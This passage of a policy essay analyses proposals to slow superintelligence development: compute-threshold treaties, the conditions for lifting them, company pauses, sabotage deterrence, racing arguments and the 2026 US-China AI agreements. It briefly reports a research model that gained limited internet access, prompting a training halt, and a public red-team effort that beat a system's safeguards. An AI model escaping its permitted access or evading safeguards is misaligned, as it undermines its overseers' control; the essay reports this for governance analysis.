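|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Only with approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

Anyone could keep 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites, and these would take about 18 days to reach the lower computing limit and about five years to reach the upper one. Two well-known models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, each took at least four times as much computing as the upper limit would allow. People could go on using existing models, and companies could keep developing specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

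Better algorithms would weaken these limits over time. The draft cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. It can also fall suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the requirement about sevenfold.

More recent evidence makes this problem look worse. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in ability, and that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, a figure 100 times the draft's upper limit. If the computing needed for a given ability kept falling by two-thirds each year, a permitted run could match a 10²⁶ run of 2026 in a little over four years. If it fell by five-sixths each year, which is closer to a 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues, this would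 take about two and a half years.

The draft would therefore also ban research towards more capable general AI and research that would make the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would check that developers used only methods on an approved list in the permitted medium-sized training runs. An unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think the limit on computing would fail without such restrictions. Rendall and colleagues doubt that any limit would last for ever, because better algorithms will probably eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available computers. In that case a ban would only delay superintelligence, and its value would depend on how researchers used the extra time.

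The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council, which other powerful countries could join later. They would deny AI chips to countries that stayed out. They would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions first, and could go as far as disrupting a dangerous project. Governments could adopt the agreement in stages, starting with transparency and steps to build confidence, and moving towards the full agreement as their concern grew.

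Two governments with this much authority over the world's computing could abuse it. The draft concedes that monitoring chips and tracking researchers might help an authoritarian state, but argues that the alternative would be worse, since without a ban perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. That is a fair reply if the alternative is a successful private superintelligence, but it is less reassuring to countries outside the council, which would have to give up a technology under rules that Washington and Beijing could change without them.

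A ban would also mean giving up large benefits. Scher and colleagues reply that people would keep the AI they had and could develop narrow tools for medicine or science. That reply was easier to accept in 2025, before general-purpose models solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. A ban would now halt development of the kind of system that has produced some of the most impressive results. Whether that is worthwhile depends mainly on how dangerous the next models are and how long the ban lasts.

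The United States would also lose its lead. If everyone faced the same limit, Chinese companies could legally catch up, which the draft lists among its drawbacks. This will matter little to people who believe that either country would lose control of a superintelligence, since they think staying ahead would lead to disaster, but people who think the risk is small will see it as a large concession to China.

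### When would the limits end?

Supporters of a ban disagree about when to lift it. Scher and colleagues expect it to last for decades if necessary. They suggest lifting it once experts agree that methods for controlling superintelligence work, and once researchers have been solving such problems for several years. They also want strong protection against misuse and perhaps a single, closely watched global project to do the work.

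Finke examined arms and environmental treaties as possible models for an AI pause and found that none specified what would count as success. Most only set out how a dissatisfied member could leave. This omission makes sense for germ weapons, which nobody expects to become safe, but many people who would pause AI development want to resume it eventually.

| What would relax the limits | Advantage | Weakness |
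|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Nobody can dispute it | Companies can prepare to race as soon as it arrives |
| Few accidents or attacks involving AI | Courts and insurers can measure much of the damage | Someone could stage an incident, and weaker models may be a poor guide to stronger ones |
| Approval by a council of experts | It considers the danger itself | Governments may not share the experts' priorities |
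| A single global AI project | It removes much of the rivalry | The project could become very powerful, and a country whose membership was essential could keep the limits in place by refusing to join |

Even technical safety tests can be misleading. In a trial Finke describes, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. Governments that had relaxed a treaty's limits based on the first result would have done so too soon.

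Finke therefore recommends imposing the limits at once for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them. These conditions would have to address AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If governments could not agree on them within the five years, they could extend the limits by two years or end them. A member could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took around four months, which would give members time to respond if an outsider started to build one.

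The important difference between the two proposals is what happens when governments disagree. The 2025 draft keeps the limits until enough people are satisfied, which favours the most cautious country. Finke's plan lets them expire unless governments agree to keep them. This favours the country that most wants to race, which could refuse every proposed condition and wait five years. But a government that worries about being trapped is more likely to sign an agreement with an end date, and five years of limits would be far more than the world has now.

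### Could the companies slow down by themselves?

Companies could act much faster than governments. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay in favour of slowing AI development. He also asked the American government for a narrow waiver of antitrust law, so that competitors could discuss safety without being accused of running a cartel. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

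On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Antitrust law lets a company delay its own product for almost any reason, but competitors who agree to delay together may deprive customers of better or cheaper products. This makes a joint slowdown legally risky, though it is the most useful kind because one company has little reason to wait unless the others do too. The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this for its *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law requiring every company to slow down would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement with each other.

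OpenAI had already paused some of its work on its own. On 18 August it announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October it halted all training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said it had resumed training without live internet access and could now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

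These pauses show that a leading company can stop and survive, but 11 days is only about 5 percent of a seven-month lead. If the American companies instead slowed to half speed while their Chinese rivals kept up their pace, the lead would disappear in 14 months. It might last longer, because the followers would have less to copy. The American companies would still have gained seven months for safety research, and would then have to decide whether to continue without a lead.

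A slowdown by the leading companies would also need every serious American competitor to join. Mark Zuckerberg's call in August for policies that speed up American innovation suggests that Meta would be hard to persuade. A voluntary slowdown is therefore easiest to defend as a first step. It could give companies practice at stopping safely and show governments that a halt is technically possible, but it probably could not last for the years that some researchers think they need.

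### Threatening to sabotage the leader

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy that does not require an agreement. They argued that if one country made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals could sabotage the project. They might begin by secretly corrupting a training run and, if that failed, attack the data centres or their power supplies. Each country would know this and hold back. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

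The proposal has an advantage over a treaty, because a government only has to believe that its rival is watching and would act. It does not have to trust the rival or open its own laboratories. Threats of sabotage could also support a treaty. The draft by Scher and colleagues relies on a similar threat as a last resort, since a country that openly broke the agreement might ignore sanctions.

Unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, a bid for superintelligence may look like ordinary business until late. A government would have to decide which training run to stop, and its rival would have to guess where that line was. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that cyberattacks would work well enough. If a project can continue at any one of five sites and each attack has an 80 percent chance of success, the chance of stopping all five is only 33 percent. A partial success would warn the victim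 and might lead it to hide the remaining sites.

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so bombing the other's data centres would be extremely dangerous. Neither seems likely to start a war over research that looks harmless, so the threat may not be believable. But a government might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it thought its rival was about to gain a permanent advantage. Deterrence would therefore be weakest in the early years, when a halt would be easiest, and most dangerous near the end.

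Supporters can reply that a threat can work without being certain, and that secret sabotage gives both sides a chance to avoid a public confrontation. That seems right for small attacks, which might delay a project by weeks or months. But repeated small attacks could also make both governments hide their laboratories, which would make a race more dangerous.

### Racing to stay ahead

The Trump administration says it intends to win the race. Rendall and colleagues quote the president: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a more specific reason in November 2026, saying that American laboratories' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

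Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a version of this argument in 2024 while taking the danger of losing control seriously. He argued that a country with a large lead could use part of it to work on safety at the critical moment, which would not be possible in a close race. The United States could then use its strength to negotiate an international safety regime on good terms.

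This is the best argument for racing, and it explains why some people who fear superintelligence still want to reach it first. The argument depends on the leader slowing down. With a seven-month lead, the United States would have roughly seven months for extra safety work, and nobody knows whether that would be enough. Its companies would also have to stop when they were close to building superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the administration cares much about keeping superintelligence under control, so they doubt it would use a lead this way.

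They add that China might attack before the United States finished, and that if it didn't, Washington would have to frighten Beijing into accepting its terms or disarm it at a tolerable cost. Supporters of racing reasonably worry that a Chinese superintelligence could make dictatorship permanent, but an American monopoly could give a would-be dictator in the United States much the same opportunity. Slowing down together would reduce both dangers if China complied. If China secretly continued, it could gain the lead that Aschenbrenner feared, so his argument is strongest against a slowdown that nobody can check.

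### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two presidents met three times in 2026. After the first summit, in Beijing in May, Trump said they had discussed working together on guardrails for AI. Asked which ones, he replied, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi*, 2026). A few days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the governments would hold a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026).

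Each side explained the talks differently. Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing its lead. In July, China had announced AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South. According to Financial Express' *US-China talks*, Xi described healthy competition at the White House in September as a race in which each side tries to catch up with the other, without winners and losers.

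The most definite results came from that second summit, in Washington. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House described the same dialogue and channel but called the technology "super intelligence", a term Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake.

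Researchers use "superintelligence" for a system that does not exist, while the administration now uses "super intelligence" for the chatbots people have on their phones. This could cause trouble if the governments ever negotiate a ban, because a promise to limit "super intelligence" could be read as covering nearly all AI or only systems that do not exist.

The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remained under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Euronews's headline that day was *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, back in Washington, Trump announced "joint guardrails" with Xi. "Problem is, it may be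 too super," he said, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). An agreement between two countries is compatible with rejecting global rules, but it was a change for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China.

| Subject | What the American side announced | What the Chinese side announced | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | An exchange of views on risks and benefits, with the next session by November 2026 | The same, with the next session in November 2026 | Whether it will lead to any limits |
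| Incident channel | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" | What counts as an incident, and whether a government must report it |
| Guardrails | "Joint guardrails" | Coordination on safety risks and on keeping AI under human control | What they are, when they start and how they apply |
| Military decisions | A person involved in every major military operation | Xi's general call for human control | What "major" and "involved" mean |

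Bessent announced the military understanding on 20 November. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A drone that picked out and killed one soldier on its own would break the first rule but probably not the second. The word "involved" is as vague as "major", and the Geneva talks had already failed to settle how much a person must do. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the promise will work. In the United Nations vote three weeks before the announcement, the United States had opposed negotiations on autonomous weapons and China had abstained.

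The incident channel looks more useful. If a model escaped or an automated system attacked a foreign network, a quick explanation might stop the victim from treating an accident as an attack. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 for much the same reason. The channel would also suit the confidence-building stage that begins the draft agreement, although neither government has endorsed the later stages. It would help only if officials used it even when the news was embarrassing.

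### Tighter chip controls at the same time

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. Chinese companies had been renting time there on chips they could not legally import. The rule took effect on the day the presidents met, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures.

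The controls may lengthen the American lead. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese company Moonshot expected the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. A longer lead could give American companies more time to be careful, if they chose to use it that way. It could also persuade Beijing that Washington wants safety talks only while it pulls ahead.

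Over time the controls could also make a treaty harder to verify, because tracking new chips relies on a few manufacturers, nearly all outside China. Bessent said China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, inspectors will need access to Chinese factories as well, and Washington will no longer be able to slow China by refusing to sell it chips.
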